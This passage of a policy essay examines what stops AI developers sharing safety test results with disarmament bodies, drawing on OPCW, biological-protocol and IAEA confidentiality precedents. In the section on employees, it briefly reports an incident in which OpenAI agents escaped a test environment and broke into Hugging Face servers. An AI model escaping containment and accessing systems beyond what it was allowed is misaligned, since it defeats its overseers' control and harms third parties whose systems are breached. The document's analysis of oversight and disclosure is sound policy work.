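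The outside assessor also depends on the company's goodwill. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Public authorities have found it harder than METR to see the full evidence. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report, and the company refused to supply the unredacted version. In its reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company called the missing information highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for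 others to verify METR's work".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that a good reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He asked for the report in confidence by 11 December. METR's staff have already read the evidence, so Anthropic evidently accepts some outside readers. Its answer to Byrne will indicate whether it trusts elected politicians as well as a specialist evaluator. Anthropic would probably find a committee of diplomats from competing countries harder to trust than either.

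In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been published otherwise, and argues that the US Congress should seek the full version.

### Employees who talk to outside evaluators

Even when a company agrees to cooperate, its employees have to judge what they may say. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, an AI development hub. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

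OpenAI fired three safety researchers and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its rules on handling information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

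Korbak gives a different account. He says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

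The other two cases are different. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked.

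Outsiders cannot tell which side is right, because OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish and the three have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. The dispute can make their colleagues more cautious whichever side is right. An engineer who is unsure what is allowed may tell an evaluator nothing beyond the prepared material. The letter urges OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

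A disarmament body could reduce the risk to employees by asking their company for written permission before any technical conversation. The permission would name the employees who may speak, the subjects they may discuss and the people who may receive their answers. It would protect an employee whose job was to explain a test, but not one who wanted to report something the company preferred to hide.

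### Information hazards

An information hazard is true information whose release would help someone cause harm. The developer is usually the first to decide whether to withhold it, but a government can take over the decision by classifying the subject. In the United States, for example, the law restricts much information about the design of nuclear weapons, no matter who produces it.

Detailed test results can help an attacker. Suppose a developer finds that its model can guide an amateur through most of the steps in making a toxin but gives bad advice at one of them. A delegate would regard this as an unusually precise measurement of risk, but somebody trying to make the toxin would learn which steps to leave to the model and which one to hire a chemist for. The test questions, the correct answers and the prompts that get past a model's safeguards can be just as useful to an attacker.

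Sharing dangerous results with disarmament bodies is riskier than sharing them with most other recipients. A developer can share a result with one research team or one trusted government, but a document circulated to all members of a weapons treaty reaches any member that wants the weapon. Membership doesn't prove good intentions. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments entrusted with the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, yet it ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after the treaty came into force. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

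Governments may also gain more than amateurs from a partial result. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found little sign that AI helped novices finish their tasks. A state programme already has chemists, equipment and money, so a hint useless to a novice might save it months of work.

Disarmament bodies cannot easily send documents only to the members they trust. Treaty members expect equal treatment, and those in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to cooperate on the peaceful uses of chemistry and biology. Many developing countries object to rules that divide states into those that may have sensitive technology and those that may not.

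A summary for all members would often be enough. Delegates can judge the risk from the size of the uplift and the basic facts about the test, without knowing the toxin or the step at which the model failed. But if the summary names a model that doubles people's success rate, a would-be attacker learns which model to use.

Delaying publication works for some hazards but not others. A developer can block a jailbreak and publish it a month later, as software companies do with security flaws. But it cannot change the chemistry of a nerve agent, so a recipe will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. Delay also helps little with an open-weight model, because people who have already downloaded it do not have to install a safer version.

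In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration avoided a similar problem when they built a filter to recognise dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's account, the agency drew up a list of warning signs that contained nothing sensitive. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations for testing the filter. This meant the agency could keep its secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations. The OPCW could try a similar approach for its planned list of signs that someone is misusing AI.

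A company that withholds a result as an information hazard may also be using the danger as an excuse to hide an embarrassing failure, and readers cannot tell the difference. Safety and commercial reasons can also overlap, as when Anthropic explained that its redactions kept information from other developers. Byrne complained that this reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition before public safety. A company could answer such doubts by stating the reason for each redaction and letting one qualified outsider confirm it.

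### Military secrecy

A company that supplies an army often cannot release its test records without its customer's permission. Disclosing classified records may be a crime. Contracts can also restrict the release of unclassified records. A standard clause in US defence procurement, titled "Disclosure of Information", forbids contractors to release unclassified information about a contract without written approval from the responsible official, with exceptions for information already public and for some basic research. The clause does not bind all AI companies, because they often work under prototype agreements with individually negotiated terms.

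Armed forces want to keep secret the limits of what a system can do, the places where they use it and the intelligence behind it. Disarmament bodies need to know those limits. Delegates can use an error rate to see how often targeting software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in fog, but an enemy can use the same figure to decide when to move its troop carriers.

Delaying disclosure is a poor way to resolve this conflict. An army might agree to release test results when it retires a system, but by then the supplier may have replaced the software many times. Sharing results only with an international body's staff is also difficult, because they come from many countries and few governments would show them the weaknesses of a weapon in service.

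A summary of the testing process is more promising. With its customer's permission, a supplier could state how many trials it ran, whether any took place in winter or in cities, whether the army repeated the trials, and how it reports faults found after delivery. An enemy would learn little from these facts. Delegates still wouldn't know how well the system worked, but they could tell whether the supplier had seriously tried to find out.

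Suppliers may also be freer to share information than their current practice suggests. A drone maker that tests a new product at its own expense, before any army has ordered it, may have no duty to a customer to keep the results secret. It would still have to consider its trade secrets and its country's export rules.

### Export control and privacy law

Export controls are meant to keep weapons and related technology from people who might misuse them. Under American rules, explaining a technology to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use technology and the State Department licenses military technology, so the government can refuse to let a company share controlled information.

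Export controls can make a confidential briefing harder than publication. The dual-use rules generally do not cover technology that a company has published without restrictions. If the company instead shares the material privately with selected foreign diplomats to protect its commercial interests, it may need a licence. For military technical data, companies may need approval to publish as well.

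Companies should be able to share many test results without difficulty, because a success rate does not reveal how to make anything. A company that is unsure can ask the licensing authority before the meeting. The organisers could help by sending their questions months in advance.

Privacy law mainly protects the people in a company's misuse records. The European Union's data protection law regulates transfers of personal data to international organisations as well as foreign countries. The law does not apply to truly anonymous data, so a developer could report how many accounts it had closed for attempts to design toxic chemicals, but it would need a legal basis to hand over the conversations from those accounts.

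Small totals can reveal who a user is. If a company reports that it blocked one virologist in a small country, colleagues may be able to guess who it was. The company could combine figures from several countries or wait to report until it has more cases. To provide stronger evidence, it could let an outside reviewer visit its premises to read a sample of the conversations, and publish only the reviewer's conclusions.

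### Competition and securities law

Competition law forbids rivals from making agreements that harm their customers, and companies worry that discussing safety together could look like such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers across the United States.

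The suit concerns a proposal to slow AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs trace the coordination to a statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed in July. They argue that a joint slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. These are allegations, and the court would have to decide whether agreeing in public amounts to an illegal deal.

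The plaintiffs in the antitrust suit do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or any other agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A developer that sends its own test results to the OPCW is also acting alone, which is very different from what the suit describes.

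The antitrust risk would increase if a disarmament body brought several developers together and they began to discuss their plans. If they agreed to withhold any model above a certain uplift score, for example, this might be good for safety, but a customer could call it an agreement to restrict supply. Organisers can avoid most of the risk by collecting each company's answers separately, combining them without the companies' involvement, and keeping prices and release dates off the agenda.

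Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated such discussions "or at least enable[d]" them. In November, most of the competition experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a special exemption from competition law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Published guidance on sharing safety evidence would remove a reason for companies to stay silent and stop them from using competition law as an excuse.

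Securities law protects investors from misleading statements and from people who trade on secret information. A company that tells diplomats about a serious failure may be disclosing information that would move its share price. American rules on selective disclosure mainly target listed companies that tip off investors and analysts, so an ordinary briefing for diplomats would not normally break them. However, a delegate who then traded the company's shares could face serious penalties for insider trading.

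The company could avoid this problem by publishing the information at the same time. If the details must stay secret, it can require everyone present to keep them confidential and not to trade. Summaries carry a different legal risk, because a company that reports its successes and omits a known failure may mislead investors as well as delegates. Its lawyers may therefore prefer a vague statement or none at all.

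### Pressure from the company's own government

A government can discourage a company from speaking without passing a law against it. The government may be the company's largest customer, and it may also oppose the forum, as the United States did when it voted against the Geneva exchanges and did not attend. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how much pressure a government can put on a supplier.

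In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was willing to support most military work but would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department, in an AI strategy memorandum, to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days. The department wanted Anthropic to accept that standard and drop its two exceptions.

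Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve them. He said the department had threatened to stop using Anthropic's models, label the company a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to make it remove the limits.

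The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said the department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. This is a serious argument because an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters for its military choices. The two sides disagreed at least as much about who should set the limits as about what the limits should be.

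On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic went to court in March, and the first rulings, neither of them final, differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that Anthropic was likely to show they were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another law while it considered the case.

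The dispute was about contract terms, and none of these documents concerns evidence given to a foreign or international body. But the dispute is still relevant to a supplier's freedom to speak abroad. Delegates to the autonomous weapons talks would have good reason to ask Anthropic about Amodei's view of reliability, which he stated publicly without giving test results. If an Anthropic engineer presented test results in Geneva, the results might undermine the US government's position. Lin's ruling suggests that American law offers some protection for such criticism, but Anthropic had to go to court to get it.

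Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract. A small drone maker with one military customer might not survive a similar dispute, and OpenAI's agreement the same day shows that a government may have other suppliers ready. Executives can recognize these risks without an explicit threat.

Summaries, delays and closed meetings do little to reduce this kind of pressure, because the government may object to the company taking part at all. A supplier would be safer if it answered a factual question that the organisers had asked every company in the same words, and left the policy argument to others. Its government could still object, but would find it harder to accuse the company of campaigning against it.

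### Chinese companies

Chinese companies face the same five obstacles, but the state has broader legal powers to restrict what they share. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers defence, diplomacy, the economy, and science and technology. Officials decide what is secret and can classify information after a company has produced it. The revised law also provides for protecting "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A company may therefore find it hard to know in advance what it can safely say at a foreign meeting.

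The Data Security Law of 2021 also restricts exports of "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. Companies must generally pass a government security assessment before they send such data abroad. Rules issued in 2024 made the category somewhat clearer. For the purposes of the assessment, a company need not treat data as important unless the authorities have notified the company or published a description that covers the data.

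Article 36 of the same law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The OPCW and UNIDIR are neither, so the article's wording does not stop a company from answering them. A cautious lawyer might still ask the authorities first.

The clearest restriction concerns cybersecurity. Under Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021, anyone who discovers an unpublished software flaw may not give the details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's supplier. If a Chinese developer's model found such a flaw during a test, the company could not include the details in a confidential report to a UN body. A summary that gave only the number of flaws found would be much safer.

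Governments can also apply pressure informally. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Like the American export rules, the advice reflects concern about what experts say to foreigners, but companies can read the American rules and apply for a licence.

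Some Chinese companies do share information about risks. DeepSeek's researchers published safety tests alongside their 2025 paper in *Nature*. Chemical.AI showed the OPCW's working group that its software could propose routes to sarin and VX in seconds, a more direct account of a product's misuse potential than Google DeepMind gave the same group. The demonstration took place in Shanghai, at a meeting of an official body in which China takes part, and that setting may have made it easier for the company to speak. An invitation through the Chinese government, or a meeting held in China, may therefore work better than a direct request from Geneva.

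Disarmament bodies can also learn about many Chinese models without asking companies for confidential information. Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which any qualified laboratory can test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. China and other states may distrust tests by a rival government, so results from a laboratory acceptable to both sides would be more persuasive. Such a laboratory could measure what the models can do, but the companies would still hold the records of what Chinese customers have tried to do with them.

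## How have earlier treaties handled the secrets of private firms?

Chemical and nuclear companies also have trade secrets, yet international inspectors enter their plants. Governments secured access to chemical plants through the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, with the industry's support. They tried to negotiate similar access for biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States objected that the plan would endanger business and military secrets.

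### Why chemical firms let inspectors in

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not agree at first on whether anyone should inspect private plants. Throughout the 1970s Western governments demanded international on-site inspections, while the Soviet Union and its allies wanted each state mainly to check itself, according to UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide written during the talks. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections that no party could refuse, but only of government facilities. American officials had in mind the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Two years later they added private sites that supplied a government. By then the Soviet Union wanted to cover every private installation, including plants that American companies owned abroad.

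The American chemical industry once opposed any ban on chemical weapons. Some firms made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against US ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, traces the industry's later change of position to the Vietnam War, when companies learned from public anger over napalm and Agent Orange that military work could ruin their reputation.

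The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical production capacity, began to support a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made the weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also wanted to help write the rules rather than leave that to others, and they knew that opposing a ban would look bad.

In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra to discuss the planned Chemical Weapons Convention. They included diplomats and representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. The conference led to an industry forum that met regularly with the treaty's negotiators in Geneva. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American chemical industry association's working group on the treaty, said that industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would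 work technically.

The draft Chemical Weapons Convention applied inspections to plants that made dual-use chemicals, most of them in the West. In 1991 chemical trade associations asked negotiators to go further and cover any plant in the world that could make a chemical weapon or its ingredients. This was partly in their own interest, because a larger pool would make each plant less likely to be inspected and put foreign competitors under the same rules. The negotiators expanded coverage, but by less than the associations wanted. The US government had liked the idea until it considered the effect on its own military sites, and some developing countries wanted to spare their young industries from inspection.

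Companies also tested the procedures before accepting them. The American association ran seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. By June 1989, governments had also held enough trials for the chair of the consultations to submit a final report, the UN's *National trial inspections* (1989).

In an American trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, the organisers assigned a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant to join the inspection team as a spy and learn as much as he could. He worked out enough about the process from the equipment and records to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, since he had two and a half days, no inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team.

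The Office concluded that inspections would only slightly increase the spying that chemical firms already faced. Its evidence included a 1992 survey in which 8 of 11 chemical companies reported attempts to take their secrets. Current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of the chemical industry's incidents. The survey is weak evidence because only 246 of 5,000 companies replied, and victims had more reason to reply. Even so, a rival seems to have little reason to place an agent in an international inspectorate and wait for the right factory to be inspected when it could bribe an employee.

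### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose a company makes 40 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink. A single chemical step turns it into mustard agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into schedules according to the danger they pose and their ordinary uses, and thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2. The rules for routine inspections are lighter for chemicals that are more common in industry.

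| Chemicals | Yearly amount that brings inspections | Notice | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The company first reports to its national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. It states how much thiodiglycol it made, used, imported and exported in the past year, and what it expects for the next. An unexpected order may require it to amend the forecast five days before production starts. According to an Indian government document on the legal database Indian Kanoon, such an authority checks that the figures are accurate, consistent and complete, and negotiates the terms of inspections.

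The state then sends its declaration to the OPCW, within 90 days of the end of the year if it covers past activities. Under the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the OPCW routinely gives states' declarations to the other member states, which may include the home governments of the company's competitors. Member states that receive the information must protect it at its assigned level of secrecy.

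Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state that declares information classifies it as restricted, protected or highly protected, and a company that wants a higher level has to persuade its government. The OPCW's Director-General can also treat information as confidential. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) requires him or her to weigh the damage that disclosure could do to a firm, and any advantage it would give to another, against the needs of verification. A state may not use secrecy to hide a violation or to withhold what the treaty entitles other members to see.

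Inspectors then visit the plant on 48 hours' notice. The Office of Technology Assessment expected a typical team of six to ten people. After an initial visit, the OPCW and the state normally agree in writing which areas the team may enter, where it may take samples and which records it may read. The company is closely involved in these talks. The team inspects the equipment, audits the records and analyses samples to check whether the plant makes weapons, whether the declared amounts are right and whether any of the chemical has gone missing.

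To protect its secrets during the visit, the company may cover a machine whose shape would interest a rival, or keep a research laboratory off the route. If its process depends on a secret catalyst, the inspectors can sample the raw material and the finished product but not the mixture in between. The company can also ask the inspectors to do their testing at the plant and check only whether the samples contain chemicals that the treaty controls.

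Under these arrangements, called managed access, inspectors check a fact while the site shields unrelated secrets. A state that blocks one way of answering a legitimate question has to help the inspectors find another. For example, if the plant's managers will not open a locked room, they might offer its purchase records.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin, a quarterly on the treaty, explains that inspectors who were refused access usually became more suspicious and demanded more of it. A technique called random selective access was meant to prevent this. At a site with forty similar sensitive rooms, for example, the inspectors might choose four to inspect. The managers can keep most of the site closed, but they cannot know in advance which rooms to clean up.

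After an inspection, the inspectors' report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. They may not keep notes on unrelated things they saw. If the report is still too revealing, the OPCW must make it less sensitive before sending it to anyone other than the inspected state. Particularly sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant until the next visit.

A site can receive at most two routine inspections a year, and most receive far fewer. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, with several thousand sites eligible.

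### What happens when a secret gets out

OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the Confidentiality Annex forbids them to reveal confidential information even after that. The Director-General must promptly investigate if there is enough evidence of a leak or if a member state alleges one. Guilty staff face disciplinary measures, and although they normally have immunity from national courts, the Director-General may waive it in a serious case. A special commission deals with disputes between a state and the organisation.

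Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company cannot itself demand an investigation into a leak of its secrets, so it must ask its government to make the complaint. Even if the company proves the leak, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is not liable for what its staff reveal. American firms saw this gap early and wanted their own government to pay for the damage. The 1998 US law that put the treaty into effect allowed some claims of this kind. It also requires officials to obtain a warrant if a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection.

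Congress went further and barred the government from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. The ban reassures American companies, but other states might want a second opinion from a foreign laboratory in a disputed case.

### The biological protocol that failed

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added yearly declarations, investigations of suspected violations, and short visits to declared sites that were not under suspicion.

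The American drug industry's trade association accepted the declarations and investigations proposed under the Biological Weapons Convention protocol but opposed the visits, which it thought would endanger trade secrets and the reputation of innocent plants. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, an August 2000 paper by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, written jointly by industry representatives and members of the Federation of American Scientists, set out what the two sides could agree on. It called for American law to let each site's managers decide what inspectors could see. Managers know best which information is secret, but they also have the most to hide if something is wrong.

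The same drug association and the main biotechnology association had supported ratifying the chemical treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, so the industry did not object to inspectors on principle. It had a particular reason to fear biological inspections, because an inspector could take a few cells of a valuable bacterium and they could be grown again elsewhere, whereas no inspector can carry away a chemical reactor. According to a US bill of 1999, losing one strain could cost a company a large part of its investment.

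On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not support the Biological Weapons Protocol even with changes. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) makes two objections about commercial secrets. The first is that a company would have to hide a great deal, because a plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market and an ordinary-looking arrangement of equipment can be what makes it efficient. The second is that hiding so much would make the company look guilty.

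Mahley also argued that the model used for chemical weapons did not fit biological ones. Relatively few plants make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, and their corrosion-resistant equipment makes them recognisable, so an undeclared plant is suspicious. By contrast, the United States alone had thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of sites relevant to biological weapons, and the list kept changing. The protocol would have covered only a sample of these sites, and visitors would have gone to only some of the sites in that sample.

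Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered these points one by one. They list eleven practice visits, nine of them to industrial, vaccine or drug facilities, and report that the visits put secrets at minimal risk. The protocol would have allowed at most seven random visits to a country each year, each by at most four people for two days, while the US Food and Drug Administration made about 22,000 inspections a year. They also note that Mahley told Congress in September 2000 that inspections under the chemical treaty had not sacrificed sensitive information, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection in biology.

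The practice visits are good evidence that a cooperative plant can protect its secrets, though the list includes no American visit and governments that supported the protocol had reason to report success. The low number of visits weakens the complaint about the burden on industry but strengthens the complaint that visits would miss cheats, because seven a year are unlikely to find a hidden programme among thousands of sites. Pearson and colleagues rightly reply that a cheat could never be sure of escaping notice at a declared site, but a careful cheat would work at an undeclared one.

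Historians usually treat commercial secrecy as one of several reasons the BWC protocol talks failed. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the protocol (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). But the Pentagon and the CIA had their own reason to dislike visits, which might have exposed secret research on defence against biological weapons. The US government had also made companies warier of foreign inspectors in 1994, when it arranged for a Russian team to visit a Pfizer plant in Indiana and handled the visit badly.

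Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed even without US opposition. Russia wanted definitions and permitted quantities that could have hidden a weapons programme. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to dismantle controls on exports of biological equipment. The Western countries disagreed about how closely to copy the chemical weapons treaty, and every decision needed consensus. Pearson and colleagues, however, point out that speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had just backed the chair's text as the basis for a deal. Both accounts may be right, because a state can accept a text as a basis for negotiation and still block the final agreement.

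Neither source is neutral, since Ward had been deputy head of the US delegation and Pearson and colleagues had argued for the protocol for years. On the evidence, the drug companies probably weakened the plan for visits and gave Washington a respectable argument against the protocol, but they were not strong enough to defeat it alone.

### How nuclear inspectors keep secrets

*The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) begins its review of precedents for the chemical treaty with the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, it must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and may require only the minimum information it needs. A state can insist that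 inspectors read especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. It can also reject individual inspectors.

Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, were a hard case because their design is useful both to competitors and to anyone trying to build a bomb. In the early 1980s a group of governments agreed on a compromise with the IAEA and the European nuclear agency, Euratom. Inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls each year, and had to be let in within about two hours of asking. That gave an operator enough time to cover secret components, but an operator who had been making bomb-grade uranium would struggle to rebuild the pipework before inspectors entered.

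After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme, partly at sites it had never declared. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that each state may choose to join. States that join must also declare activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and relevant research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. A state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or knowledge useful for making weapons, provided that the IAEA can still satisfy itself that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

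More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force, but a state can still stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021. The IAEA's confidential reports to member states on Iran have often reached journalists within hours, so a company's secrets are safest when they are left out of reports that go to governments.

### Does any of this fit AI?

The inspectors at the thiodiglycol plant can compare how much material came in with how much went out, so a missing tonne shows up in the records. Nuclear inspectors account for plutonium in much the same way. This method can't detect the copying of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, because nothing goes missing. Biology poses a similar problem, since a stolen cell can grow into a full culture. Inspectors could count a developer's chips, but that would show how much computing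 the company could do, not what its model has learned.

Because a model's weights can be copied, a leak would also do more harm. The spy at Luling left with useful ideas about a process, but a rival would still have needed to build a plant, whereas a spy with a model's weights could run the model the same day. But an inspector can test a model without taking the weights, by typing questions into it on the developer's own computers and taking away only the answers. This is close to testing a sample at the plant.

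Location is a harder problem. A chemical plant stays in one place, and the state it is in is responsible for it. A company in California may run its model in data centres in several countries for customers in a hundred more, and it is not obvious which government should declare what. The model can also change between visits. Two inspections a year may be enough for a plant whose reactors last for decades, but a developer can loosen its safeguards at any time, as Anthropic did in August. Training the largest models takes very large data centres, which are fixed and hard to hide, but inspecting one from the inside would reveal little about dangerous abilities without access to the software.

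During an inspection prompted by a suspected violation, the Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules let a site protect its secrets by logging off its computer systems. At an AI company, the inspection could not continue after that, because the evidence would be on those systems.

Chemical inspectors also have an easier question to answer than AI inspectors would. They can test a sample for sarin, and a negative result reveals nothing about the plant's business. The treaty's ban also covers unlisted toxic chemicals, but routine inspections depend on its schedules of listed ones. AI models have no equivalent list. A model's danger depends on the task, the user, the safeguards and the tools around it, so inspectors would have to report a degree of uplift rather than a yes or no. A precise answer may also be an information hazard, which is rarely true of a report confirming that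 a factory makes civilian products.

Some narrower questions would suit AI better, such as whether a given version of a model provides a workable way to make any chemical on the treaty's schedules. Evaluators could report only yes or no, but they would still need experts to judge what counts as workable. A "no" would also cover only the prompts they tried, while a test for sarin covers the whole sample.

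The largest difference is that AI developers have no legal duty to report to a disarmament body or admit its inspectors. The thiodiglycol maker has to report, and if it refuses entry, an American official can ask a judge for a warrant. Under managed access, a site that hides something from inspectors must still help them settle their question, whereas METR could not demand such help when Anthropic redacted its assessment.

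AI companies may also lack reasons that chemical companies had for accepting the duty. Chemical companies had stopped making chemical weapons before they supported the ban, while several AI developers now sell to armed forces and hope to sell more. The ban also left the market for paint and pesticides intact, whereas limits on AI might apply to the same models that developers sell to everyone.

### What still carries over

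Much of the OPCW's confidentiality system could work outside the chemical industry. An AI company could reasonably expect the people who read its secrets to sign lasting secrecy agreements, take no notes on unrelated matters, and face punishment for a leak. It could keep its most sensitive documents on its own premises, as nuclear states can. It should also settle in advance who would compensate it for a leak, because the OPCW does not pay compensation and a company with one valuable product may not survive without it.

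The trade associations' request of 1991 suggests that companies will accept more scrutiny if their competitors face it too. A developer that volunteers its test results alone may give an advantage to rivals that disclose nothing. Equal treatment would be difficult to arrange while the main developers are in the United States and China. Powerful states can avoid it through exemptions. The nuclear treaty never obliged the United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, to accept safeguards at its civilian sites, though it offered to.

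The talks on biological weapons suggest that negotiators should involve companies before governments have fixed their positions. Drug firms came to the debate over visits with bad memories of the Pfizer visit, whereas chemical firms had taken part in years of meetings and trial inspections by the time the chemical weapons treaty was ready.

Trials are also the easiest part to copy, because they need no treaty and a company can stop whenever it likes. Monsanto's trial is the best model because it measured what the company feared. An AI developer could let a practice team examine one of its safety tests and ask an engineer on the team to collect as much secret information as possible. If the engineer learned the training methods, the company would know what to conceal next time. If the engineer learned only the test result, the company's lawyers would have one less reason to refuse an inspection.

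## Can a company's interests distort the evidence it gives?

A company's interests can distort its evidence, most clearly through what the company leaves out. Companies decide which meetings to attend and which results to mention, so a disarmament body may be misled even if every statement it hears is true. It is much harder to show that company influence has changed what states agree to.

### The capture argument

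Regulatory capture is an industry's undue influence over the rules, norms or standards meant to govern it. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun apply the idea to the UN and REAIM talks in their 2026 SIPRI essay *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, which draws on the institute's report *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*.

The argument is that states lack technical knowledge, so they rely on the firms that have it, and those firms choose what to show and how to describe it. Policy then drifts towards what suits the firms, even if nobody lies and no company has a vote.

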